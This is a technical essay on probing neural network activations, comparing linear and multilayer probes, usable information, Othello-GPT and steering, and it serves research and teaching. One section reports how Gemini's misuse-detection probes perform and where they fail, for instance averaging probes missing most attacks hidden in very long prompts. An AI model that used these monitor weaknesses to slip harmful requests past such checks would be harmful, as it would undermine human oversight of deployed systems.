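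The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its input layer. When measured by subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself faded, and that information from context remained usable much deeper into the network. Conditioning made the layers' results more alike for grammatical relations but did not change them for named entities or sentiment.

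The baseline can be any feature of the input. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity to check datasets, with a fine-tuned language model as the family. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the full text gave 0.649 bits about the label and a list of offensive words gave 0.563, so a model could learn little more from the rest of the tweet.

Conditional probing still requires choosing a probe family, and a flexible family can credit a layer with computation done by the probe. Suppose the baseline and the layer are independent, uniformly random bits a and b, and the target T is their exclusive-or. With a linear family, b adds no usable information about T beyond a, but with a multilayer family it adds 1 bit, even though b alone carries no information about T and only the probe has compared a with b.

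### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* uses probes of many complexities instead of choosing one level. The researcher plots the accuracy of each trained probe against its complexity and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, up to some maximum complexity, summarises the representation in one number.

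The paper argues that pursuing only accuracy or only simplicity leads to an absurd result. If only accuracy matters, the invertibility argument implies that the best probe tells us about the sentence rather than the representation. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is a plain list of words, because a very simple probe can use little besides a word's identity, which a list makes as accessible as possible.

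*Pareto Probing* measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is easier to penalise during training than the rank. For multilayer probes, it used the share of training labels that a probe could memorise after the labels were shuffled. Shuffling gives each occurrence of a word its own random label, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

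On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both fastText and a set of vectors with one entry per word gave higher accuracy than multilingual BERT at every nuclear norm. The comparison with the one-per-word vectors may be unfair to BERT, because training adjusted those vectors along with the probe, and the penalty in the paper's formula covers only the probe's matrix. The paper attributes the results to the task, noting that looking up each word's usual tag already gives 86% accuracy in English.

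It recommends predicting whole parse trees instead. On that task, BERT's area was larger than fastText's in four of five languages, for example 0.57 against 0.40 in English. In Marathi, which has very little training data, fastText was slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25.

Each limit on complexity defines a family of probes, so the frontier gives results for a series of families, each contained in the next. The order of the series also depends on which complexity measure the researcher chooses. Nuclear norm and capacity to memorise can rank the same two probes differently, and *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that the choice of measure will affect how much linguistic structure a researcher finds.

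### Limiting the data instead of the probe

Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information. They would rather use a flexible probe and restrict how much it knows about the task, which means restricting its training data. They do this with the learner-based measure described earlier, which they call Bayesian mutual information:

I_θ(R → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

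where d is the data seen so far and H_θ is the cross-entropy of the learner's predictions. The earlier example of two layers and 800 lion photographs shows how this differs from usable information. The invented losses in that example give the following values, in bits:

| Labels seen | Easy layer | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

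If neither probe can improve further, the usable information is 0.80 bits for both layers, and the layers differ only in the earlier rows. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, the curve ends at the usable information of the learner's family even if that family doesn't contain the true distribution.

They drew such curves for four languages, training probes on anywhere from one example to the full dataset. In English, parts of speech were easier to extract from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, than from BERT or RoBERTa. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, they were about as easy to extract from multilingual BERT as from fastText. Random vectors, one for each word, needed far more data than fastText but slowly caught up, most visibly in English. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so carry the same information.

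The curves also led Pimentel, who co-wrote both papers, to withdraw the claim in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to be informative. The curves show that the representations differ clearly on this task when there is little data.

A learner's predictions after a hundred examples depend on its prior, so the choice of prior affects the measurement, as the choice of probe family did. Pimentel and Cotterell used probes with up to two hidden layers and a broad normal prior on the weights, and approximated the learner by its single most probable set of weights. A different prior would change the early part of the curve, the part that distinguishes representations.

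### A probe shaped like part of the network

To find out how much information a network component could extract from the activations it receives, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes training a probe with the same architecture as that component. For the last layer of a classifier, this gives a linear probe, which was Alain and Bengio's original reason for using one. Many components deeper in a network are not linear, so the principle gives no reason to prefer linear probes there.

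The paper applies this to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. A head multiplies the words' vectors by two matrices, K and Q, and computes a score for each pair of words:

αᵢⱼ = (KRᵢ)ᵀ(QRⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ that sum to one for each word. The probe has the same form, but its K and Q start out random and are trained to predict parse trees. It gives each tree a probability equal to the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the sum of this product over all possible trees.

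An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits (90%) from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted much less from an untrained network of the same design. When K and Q had to be equal, so that the weights depended on a symmetric comparison as in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, the best result fell to 23 bits. A probe that is more restricted than the component can therefore underestimate how much information the component can access.

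The percentages are approximate, because the 31.2 bits come from another trained network and could be too low. The probe doesn't exactly match an attention head either, because it divides by the sum over all trees to make its links form a consistent tree, and no head performs that step. The paper claims only that a head could extract this information. BERT's own heads, with their trained weights, produced nothing that closely resembled a parse tree.

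### How much the family decides

Each of these methods needs a probe family, a prior or a measure of complexity, so a critic can say that the conclusion now depends on that choice. The choice can even reverse the order of two layers. Suppose one layer stores the bits a and b, and another stores a copy of their exclusive-or that is wrong 10% of the time. If the probes predict the exclusive-or, the noisy copy scores higher with a linear family (0.531 bits to 0) but lower with a multilayer family (0.531 bits to 1).

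Xu and colleagues found a practical case in work on fairness, where developers sometimes train features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network trained to recover it. On three standard datasets, the resulting features had little usable information about the attribute for the type of network used in training, but usually had more for other types.

One reply is that the family is a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, so the result ought to depend on it. The structural probe's hypothesis about squared distances, for example, was informative because it could have failed. Hewitt and colleagues say researchers should choose the family for reasons outside the measurement, and they note that description length also requires this choice. The reply is much weaker when a researcher tries several families and reports the one with the highest score.

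Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, go further and treat the choice as useful, because it lets researchers decide what "similar" should mean for their purpose. They measure how much of the variance in each of two layers can be recovered from the other with the best map from a stated family, and take the lower of the two values as the similarity. They prove that enlarging the family never lowers the measured similarity. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, similarity rose as the family grew from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all linear maps with a constant.

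Their more surprising result suggests that measures which appear to involve no family have one built in, so avoiding probes doesn't avoid the choice of family. Two standard similarity measures, CKA and RSA, compare the geometry of two sets of activations without training anything. Both closely followed the recoverable variance under rotation and rescaling, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. Almudévar and Ortega tested this link only on simple fully connected image networks, and none of their experiments included transformers.

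Hewitt offers a different defence, arguing that a network knows what it makes easier to predict. He imagines one box that solves hard logic puzzles but prints its answers in two invented words, and another that only prints a serial number for each puzzle. A short translation makes the first box useful, but anyone using the second still has to solve every puzzle. If someone later finds a better decoder, the network hasn't learned anything new, because the earlier extraction result was only a lower bound on what it knew.

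This defence depends on comparing the activations with the input, and the result depends on the probe family. Suppose the input contains a and b as separate numbers. If a network only copies them, the activations contain no more usable information than the input for either linear or multilayer probes, which is correct. If the network computes the exclusive-or of a and b and stores it, the usable information about the exclusive-or rises from 0 bits to 1 for linear probes. For multilayer probes, it is 1 bit in both the input and the activations, so the measure does not reflect the network's computation.

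## How to read a gap between linear and multilayer probes

Since usable information depends on the probe family, a researcher can learn something by running a linear and a multilayer probe on the same activations. The gap between their scores depends both on how the layer stores the property and on how well training worked for each probe. The researcher therefore can't conclude from a much higher multilayer score alone that the layer stores the property non-linearly, or from matching scores alone that it stores the property linearly.

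Let H_lin and H_mlp be the lowest cross-entropies that the two families can reach, and let e_lin and e_mlp be the amounts by which the trained probes exceed them. Then

observed gap = (H_lin − H_mlp) + e_lin − e_mlp

The term in brackets is the information that only the multilayer family can use. It can't be negative, because a multilayer probe with enough hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, using the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. But the observed gap can be zero or negative if the multilayer probe is harder to learn from the data. It can also be positive just because the researcher trained the linear probe badly.

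### Equal scores

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) tested whether the answers to multiple-choice questions about medical images can be read from the activations of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. It trained a linear probe on the vector for the last input token, using at most 1,000 labelled questions, and then tried a small multilayer probe on the same vectors. The table gives averages over three collections of questions, in per cent.

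| Model | Linear accuracy | Multilayer accuracy | Linear macro-F1 | Multilayer macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.4 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.3 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 81.1 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the relevant clinical knowledge is largely linearly separable within a single layer. The accuracies support using a linear probe for this task with this amount of data, but they don't rule out that the layer encodes information about the answer non-linearly, because a large e_mlp could hide a real difference. A vector of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million products of pairs, and it would be hard to train a probe to find one useful product among them from 1,000 labels.

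The macro-F1 scores suggest that the multilayer probe did have trouble. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each possible answer, where each score combines missed cases and false alarms. Rare answers count as much as common ones, so poor performance on them lowers macro-F1 a lot. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the multilayer probe is level with the linear probe on accuracy but 11 points behind on macro-F1.

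The test is also too small to detect a modest gap. With 500, 415 and 263 test questions in the three collections, each average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points (the error in the difference is probably smaller, since both probes were tested on the same questions). The choice of questions and layer seems to affect accuracy even more. For the linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper reports 86.2% on its main sample of pathology questions and an average of 91.7% on three fresh samples. The 0.2-point gap between the linear and multilayer probes is small compared with that 5.5-point difference.

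### A gap that starts at the input

A multilayer probe can have a large advantage over a linear one before the network has done any real processing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, found this in models that forecast quantities such as electricity use. One of these models, PatchTST, cuts a series into patches of 16 values and treats each patch as a token. Its embedding multiplies the 16 values by a matrix and adds a vector for the patch's position.

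A linear probe on the embedding predicted whether a patch ended higher than it started with 94.9% to 99.9% accuracy across eight datasets. It did much worse on three properties that depend on squares of the values: the variance, the average squared step between neighbouring values, and how evenly the patch's power is spread over frequencies. For each property, it predicted which quarter of the range a patch fell into with 27.7% to 54.9% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The network's first layer raised the linear probe's accuracy on these properties by 26.7 points on average. A matched multilayer probe had already reached its maximum accuracy at the embedding.

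In this case we know the ground truth without a probe. Different patches have different embeddings, and the labels are calculated from the patch alone, so the embedding determines them completely. We can also show why the linear probe struggles. Reversing the sign of all 16 values turns a patch x into −x and leaves its variance unchanged. A linear probe gives the two patches scores of b + Wx and b − Wx. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the average loss on the pair is at least the loss of a probe that outputs b for both. If a patch and its mirror image are equally likely, the best linear probe therefore ignores the values and gains no information from them. (Real series are not perfectly symmetric, which may be why the probe beat chance by a wide margin on some datasets.)

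A hidden layer removes this obstacle. The variance of a patch of two values is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, and the two ReLU units that solved exclusive-or are enough to rank patches by variance. The multilayer probe succeeds at the embedding because it calculates the variance itself, so its score there isn't evidence about what the later layers have learned.

The linear probe's improvement is more informative because the first layer cannot have added information about the variance, so it must have put existing information into a form a linear probe can read. Kim and Kim also describe the improvement as a gain only in usable information. They traced most of it to the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately through a hidden layer and contributed on average 3.2 times as much as attention. The feed-forward contribution nearly disappeared when they cut the patches to a single value,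 and returned with patches of two values. This fits the formula above, since a patch with one value has no internal variation.

Random hidden units could also make variance easier to read, just as Alain and Bengio's untrained network made digits easier to classify. The gain is therefore evidence of learning only insofar as it exceeds the gain from an untrained layer.

If the linear score catches up with the multilayer score in later layers, the network has probably converted the information into a form that a linear probe can read, which only the multilayer probe could do before. If the gap persists, the network may store the information needed to compute a property without ever combining it. In Lee and Kondor's planted exclusive-or, for example, the gap was 50 points, and only the probe had compared the two bits.

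### A linear probe that fails late in the network

A property can also become harder to read linearly as the network processes it. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They wrote captions such as "A cup is on a table", then changed one word or phrase, for example "on" to "beneath". They trained linear probes to predict the relation from the original captions and tested whether the probes predicted the new relation from the edited ones. The scores below are accuracy minus chance.

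| Input to the probe | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vector for the whole caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Vectors of the edited word or phrase | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | 0.332 | 0.372 |

Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP largely loses the relation when it combines the sentence into one vector. A linear probe supports only the weaker claim that the relation is hard to read linearly from that vector. The vectors for original and edited captions are very similar (their average cosine similarity is 0.992, where 1 would mean the same direction) but not identical, so the whole-caption vector may still determine the relation.

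A multilayer probe on the same vectors could help settle this. If it predicted the relation well, the vectors would contain it in a non-linear form. If it also failed, the question would stay open, because the benchmark has only 1,491 spatial examples for 16 relations. The captions also make the task harder, since each describes up to five relations and the label refers to only one. When the captions were cut down to the edited sentence, CLIP's vector reached 52% of the word-count score, up from about a fifth with full captions.

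The linear result may be more relevant to CLIP's own purpose. CLIP compares a caption with an image essentially by taking the dot product of two vectors, so a relation that only a multilayer probe can read would be of little use in that comparison.

### A gap under distribution shift

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) compares linear probes on the last layer of image classifiers with linear probes on earlier layers, using images unlike the classifiers' training data. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, the best earlier layer beat the last by 6.3 points in a ResNet and by 1.3 in a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the differences were 1.6 points in the ResNet and −0.2 in the vision transformer. Some of the smaller differences may come from comparing the best of several layers with a single one.

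Non-linear probes reportedly gave results similar to those of linear probes. If the last layer had merely stored the useful features in a non-linear form, a multilayer probe should have closed most of the gap between the layers. More likely, the last layer discarded those features or mixed them so thoroughly that the probe could not recover them from the available data.

The probes in that experiment were trained on the unfamiliar kind of image. A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of data and apply it to another. Suppose a layer stores two bits a and b, the label is their exclusive-or, and the training data never include a = b = 1. On the other three combinations, exclusive-or is the same as "a or b", so a linear probe can be perfect and there is no gap. If the new data include (1,1), the linear probe gets that combination wrong, while the multilayer probe's answer depends on which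 rule it happened to learn. A gap in either direction on the new data would reflect how the probes extrapolate, since the layer stores the same two bits in both cases.

Linear probes can also transfer badly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained one on pathology questions with InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. The probe was correct on 82.2% of new pathology questions but only 57.4% of questions in a radiology collection, where a probe trained on radiology reached 83.1%.

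### Making the comparison fair

Poor tuning of the linear probe can produce most of a gap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on 12 public classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, and the best non-linear probes had 0.975. But earlier work had reached 0.944 with logistic regression, which is also linear. On one ethics task, the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training settings that they had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. If they are right, about four fifths of the apparent advantage of non-linear probes came from e_lin.

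Researchers should therefore choose the learning rate, regularisation and layer separately for each probe, with the same number of attempts for each, using data separate from the test set. They should also use this data to decide when to stop training each probe. Kim and Kim instead measured test accuracy every 500 steps and reported the highest value. This hardly matters for a gain of 27 points, but in a close comparison it would favour the probe whose accuracy fluctuates more.

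The gap also depends on the amount of training data, because a multilayer probe usually needs more than a linear one. Even the linear probe of Nourbakhsh and colleagues gained about 12 points on pathology questions as its training set grew from 50 to 1,000 examples. It is best to compare the probes at several training set sizes. If the multilayer probe is still improving at the largest size, a tie there doesn't rule out a gap with more data.

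All examples from the same input should go on the same side of the split. Garg and Shani split their captions by image, because one image could have several captions. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts contained a short attack also in the training data, and excluded those 1,711 from the test. Such overlap tends to favour the multilayer probe, which memorises better.

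Random seeds matter more for multilayer probes because training them is not a convex problem. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe with 100 seeds and used validation data to choose one. Comparing one probe's best seed with the other's typical seed would create a gap due to luck.

Finally, each probe needs its own control, as in the function-vector study, where the shuffled control sometimes scored higher than the multilayer probe itself. Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced every image with a black one and retrained their linear probe. On one collection, its accuracy with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision fell from 82.4% to 67.2%, so the images added 15.2 points and the rest came from the question text. Suppose a multilayer probe scored 85% with the images and 71% without them. It would be more accurate than the linear probe, but the images would add only 14 points, so its advantage would come from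 making better use of the text.

### Probes as detectors

When a probe is just a classifier, only its error on new data and the compute it needs matter, not how much of the task it learned itself.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. A second language model can also detect these requests, but running it on every prompt could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, and the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

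These probes score each token, then combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest linear probe averages them. Another takes a moving average along the prompt and keeps the highest value. The attention probe passes each token's activations through a small multilayer network, then takes a weighted average using weights it learns to compute from the activations. The rolling attention probe does the same within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

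The researchers trained all the probes in the table on short prompts. The test also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. The last row is for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it. All figures are percentages, and the last column is a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
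|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The non-linear probes have lower weighted errors than the linear ones, but the hidden layer is only part of the reason. The four probes differ by about five points on short attacks. On long attacks, how a probe combines tokens matters far more than whether it has a hidden layer. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001, so a probe that averages the scores would miss the attack. The plain attention probe has a hidden layer but missed 87.9% of long attacks. The linear probe with the moving average missed 1.7%, but raised many false alarms.

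The main comparison has no multilayer probe that averages its scores, so it can't separate the effect of the hidden layer from that of the pooling. The settings that hurt the linear probe on the public tasks may also have hurt it here. These problems matter little to a company choosing a detector, since it can pick the design with the lowest error. But they make the results weak evidence that Gemini encodes harmful intent non-linearly.

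More suitable training data can substitute for a better probe design. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the plain attention probe's training data, the probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks and its weighted error fell to 2.38%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

They also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probes, and the final one had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the rolling attention probe's. Such a search is legitimate for building a detector as long as the test data stay separate, but in a study of what a layer encodes, it would be an extreme case of trying many probe families and reporting the best.

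Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

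## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A detector for harmful prompts works whether or not Gemini uses the information that the probe reads. A claim about how a network reaches its output requires evidence that the network uses that information, because activations can carry information that later layers ignore. Suppose a layer stores two bits, a and b, and the next layer gives b a weight of zero. A probe can read b perfectly, and the mutual information is one bit, but changing b would not change the output. Such unused information is probably common in injective networks, because their layers also preserve details irrelevant to the task.

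In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They deliberately kept a property such as tense the same in every training example, so that it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. Networks also retained properties that varied at random in the training data.

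To test whether the network uses a property that the probe finds, a researcher can change the activations at some layer so that the probe predicts a different value, then run the remaining layers. If the network's output changes to match the new value, the network uses something that the edit changed. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the property, or the edit may have missed the part of the activations that the network uses.

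### The Othello network

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can change colour many times after someone plays there.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the list of squares played so far. It never received the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Of the four possible opening moves, one was left out of the training games for another copy, which had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network had not simply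 memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates in per cent. They had trained the "championship" network on about 112,000 games between expert players and the "synthetic" network on the random games.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
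| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Championship | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | Synthetic | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Multilayer | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Multilayer | Championship | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Multilayer | Synthetic | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's errors look like those of a probe that can detect which squares have discs but not their colours. About 47% of squares have a disc, so such a probe would be wrong 23.5% of the time if it assigned each colour at random. The linear probe's best error rate is only three percentage points lower.

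The multilayer probe's error falls to 1.7% on the synthetic network but stays near 26% on the untrained one, so the probe cannot have learned to work out the board from just any activations that preserve the moves. Li and colleagues split their data by position rather than by game, so positions from one game may be in both the training and test sets. That would have helped the probe on the untrained network too, so it can't explain the difference in error.

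To test whether the network uses the board, they changed the colour of one disc. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations R by gradient descent until the probe read the new board B′:

R′ = R − α ∂L(probe(R), B′)/∂R

Here L is the probe's cross-entropy on the new board and α is the step size. They edited only the activations at the latest move, starting at layer 4, and had to repeat the edit at every later layer because those layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits.

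Li and colleagues compared the legal moves on the new board with the same number of the network's most likely moves. They counted an error for every legal move that was missing from the network's set and every illegal move that was in it. Across 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

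This is strong evidence that the network uses the board. The probe learned only the colours of squares, not which moves were legal. To get the legal moves right on an edited board, the later layers had to apply the rules to the changed disc.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, doubted this and looked at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so these labels let it use the same calculation on every turn.

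The table shows how to convert one labelling into the other, given whose turn it is. The last column is an invented activation that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

| Player to move | Disc | Relative label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

The activation for a black disc is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and for a white disc it is the reverse. A linear probe for colour therefore has to solve an exclusive-or problem. If the turn is fixed, the activation gives the colour directly. Nanda trained a linear colour probe on only the positions with black to move, and it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its answers.

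In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on all moves with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the original labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and multilayer probes reached 98.7%.

The linear probe's accuracy also needs a control, because it was already 90.9% at the earliest point in the network. A disc belongs to whoever placed it until someone flips it, so a probe could get many squares right just from who played where. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that a linear probe with relative labels succeeds even on a one-layer network. Nanda and colleagues give a baseline from an untrained network, but its accuracy of about 35% is lower than the 53% that comes from always answering "empty",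 so it is too weak to show whether the probe relies mainly on who played where.

The edits are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer,

R′ = R + αw

where w is the linear probe's direction for the new label. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the gradient edit's 0.12. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's, which supports the relative labels without relying on a probe.

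Most of Li and colleagues' findings still hold after these results. The activations determine the colours, and the network uses the board. The mistake was to infer a non-linear representation from the gap in accuracy between the two probes. Their edit could succeed even if the network stores no colours, because changing a disc's colour while the turn stays the same also changes whether the disc is "mine". A successful edit therefore does not show that the network stores the property in the terms the researcher uses to label it.

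Nanda speculates that the multilayer probe computed the exclusive-or of the turn and the relative label. That would explain its success, but the linear result doesn't prove it, since nobody examined the probe's hidden units. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation.

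The network doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. From about move 30, it often gets all of them right at an earlier layer than the first one where the linear probe gets every square right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a simpler method late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board in this phase still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both methods. Hazineh and colleagues also report that edits work only in certain layers and at certain lengths of game.

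Edits to different properties can also differ in how well they work. A linear probe identified, with an F1 score of up to 97%, which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but smaller than that of changing a disc's owner.

### Removing a property

Another kind of intervention deletes the property instead of changing its value. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction that it used. For a single direction w of length 1, the edit is

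R′ = R − (w·R)w

after which w·R′ is zero for every input. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could predict the property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Because deleting many directions can do damage whatever they contain, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how important a property was to BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech harmed the predictions a lot, but removing phrase boundaries did almost no harm, even though ordinary probes could recover the boundaries well.

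The method removes only what a linear probe can read. Suppose a layer stores two independent bits, and later layers compute their exclusive-or and use it. No linear probe can predict the exclusive-or, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, and we would wrongly conclude from the unchanged output that the network doesn't use it. Deleting the direction for part of speech may also remove other information about the word. That loss may account for some of the harm, and deleting random directions doesn't control for it.

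### Predicting where steering works

Steering means adding a direction to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. It works for some properties and layers but not others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested which readouts predict success. The steering vector was the average activation on prompts with a target answer, such as "November", minus the average on prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the activations for the other prompts and measured how much more probable the target became.

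The logit lens, which uses the model's own final readout, was the best predictor. A trained linear probe did much worse. The table gives the increase in the target's probability when Billa steered Gemma-2-2B at the best layer, at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate, and at the layer where the trained probe was most accurate.

| Task | Best layer | Chosen by logit lens | Chosen by trained linear probe |
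|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that a linear separator exists almost anywhere in 2,304 dimensions, and that finding one is little evidence about whether steering will work. Unbalanced labels may also explain the high accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so if the probe's task was to separate target prompts from the rest, always answering "no" would be 97.7% accurate.

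A non-linear readout did not predict whether steering would work either. Billa trained a multilayer network to correct the activations before the final readout. On sequences, this readout was 91% accurate by layer 5, while the logit lens stayed at zero until layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. Billa interprets such cases as ones where the model stores the information non-linearly, and suggests that non-linear steering methods might work, but did not test any.

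That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The logit lens is one linear readout, and a different linear map might read the answer much earlier. The multilayer probe also had about 2.4 million parameters and only a few hundred prompts per task. It may have learned to work out answers from the words in the prompt, and Billa reports no control with shuffled answers like the one in the function-vector study.

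Billa ran a broader comparison on five models, using 24 pairs of answers such as Europe and Asia. The rank correlation between the logit lens's highest accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from pairs where both were near zero. Among pairs on which the lens was more than 10% accurate, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

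The logit lens has an advantage here because it uses the same final readout through which a steering vector takes effect. The lens's accuracy therefore shows how directly a layer's activations point to the answer, which is a narrower question than whether the model uses them. Gemma computes its answer about a sequence partly from the activations at layer 5, so it must use something in them. Steering failed at that layer, but this shows only that later layers don't respond to that particular vector as they would to a different sequence.

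### Edits that fool the probe

An edit can succeed only if the network uses the new activations to represent what the probe decodes from them. Gradient descent through a multilayer probe doesn't guarantee this, because the probe was trained only on activations from real inputs and its outputs on other activations can be arbitrary. Nanda was wary of Li and colleagues' method for this reason, noting that gradient descent can easily take a model far from its normal functioning.

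The exclusive-or probe from earlier shows how this can happen. It computes |a − b| with two ReLU units and outputs "different" when the result is above ½. Suppose a researcher starts from a = 0 and b = 1 and uses gradient descent to change the probe's output to "same". Gradient descent raises a and lowers b by equal amounts, and the probe's output changes when they reach 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.3 and 0.7, the probe outputs "same", but a later layer that rounds each activation to the nearest bit still gets 0 and 1. The network's output doesn't change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the comparison. If the researcher instead starts from a = b = 1 and wants the probe to output "different", both ReLU units output zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the activations unchanged.

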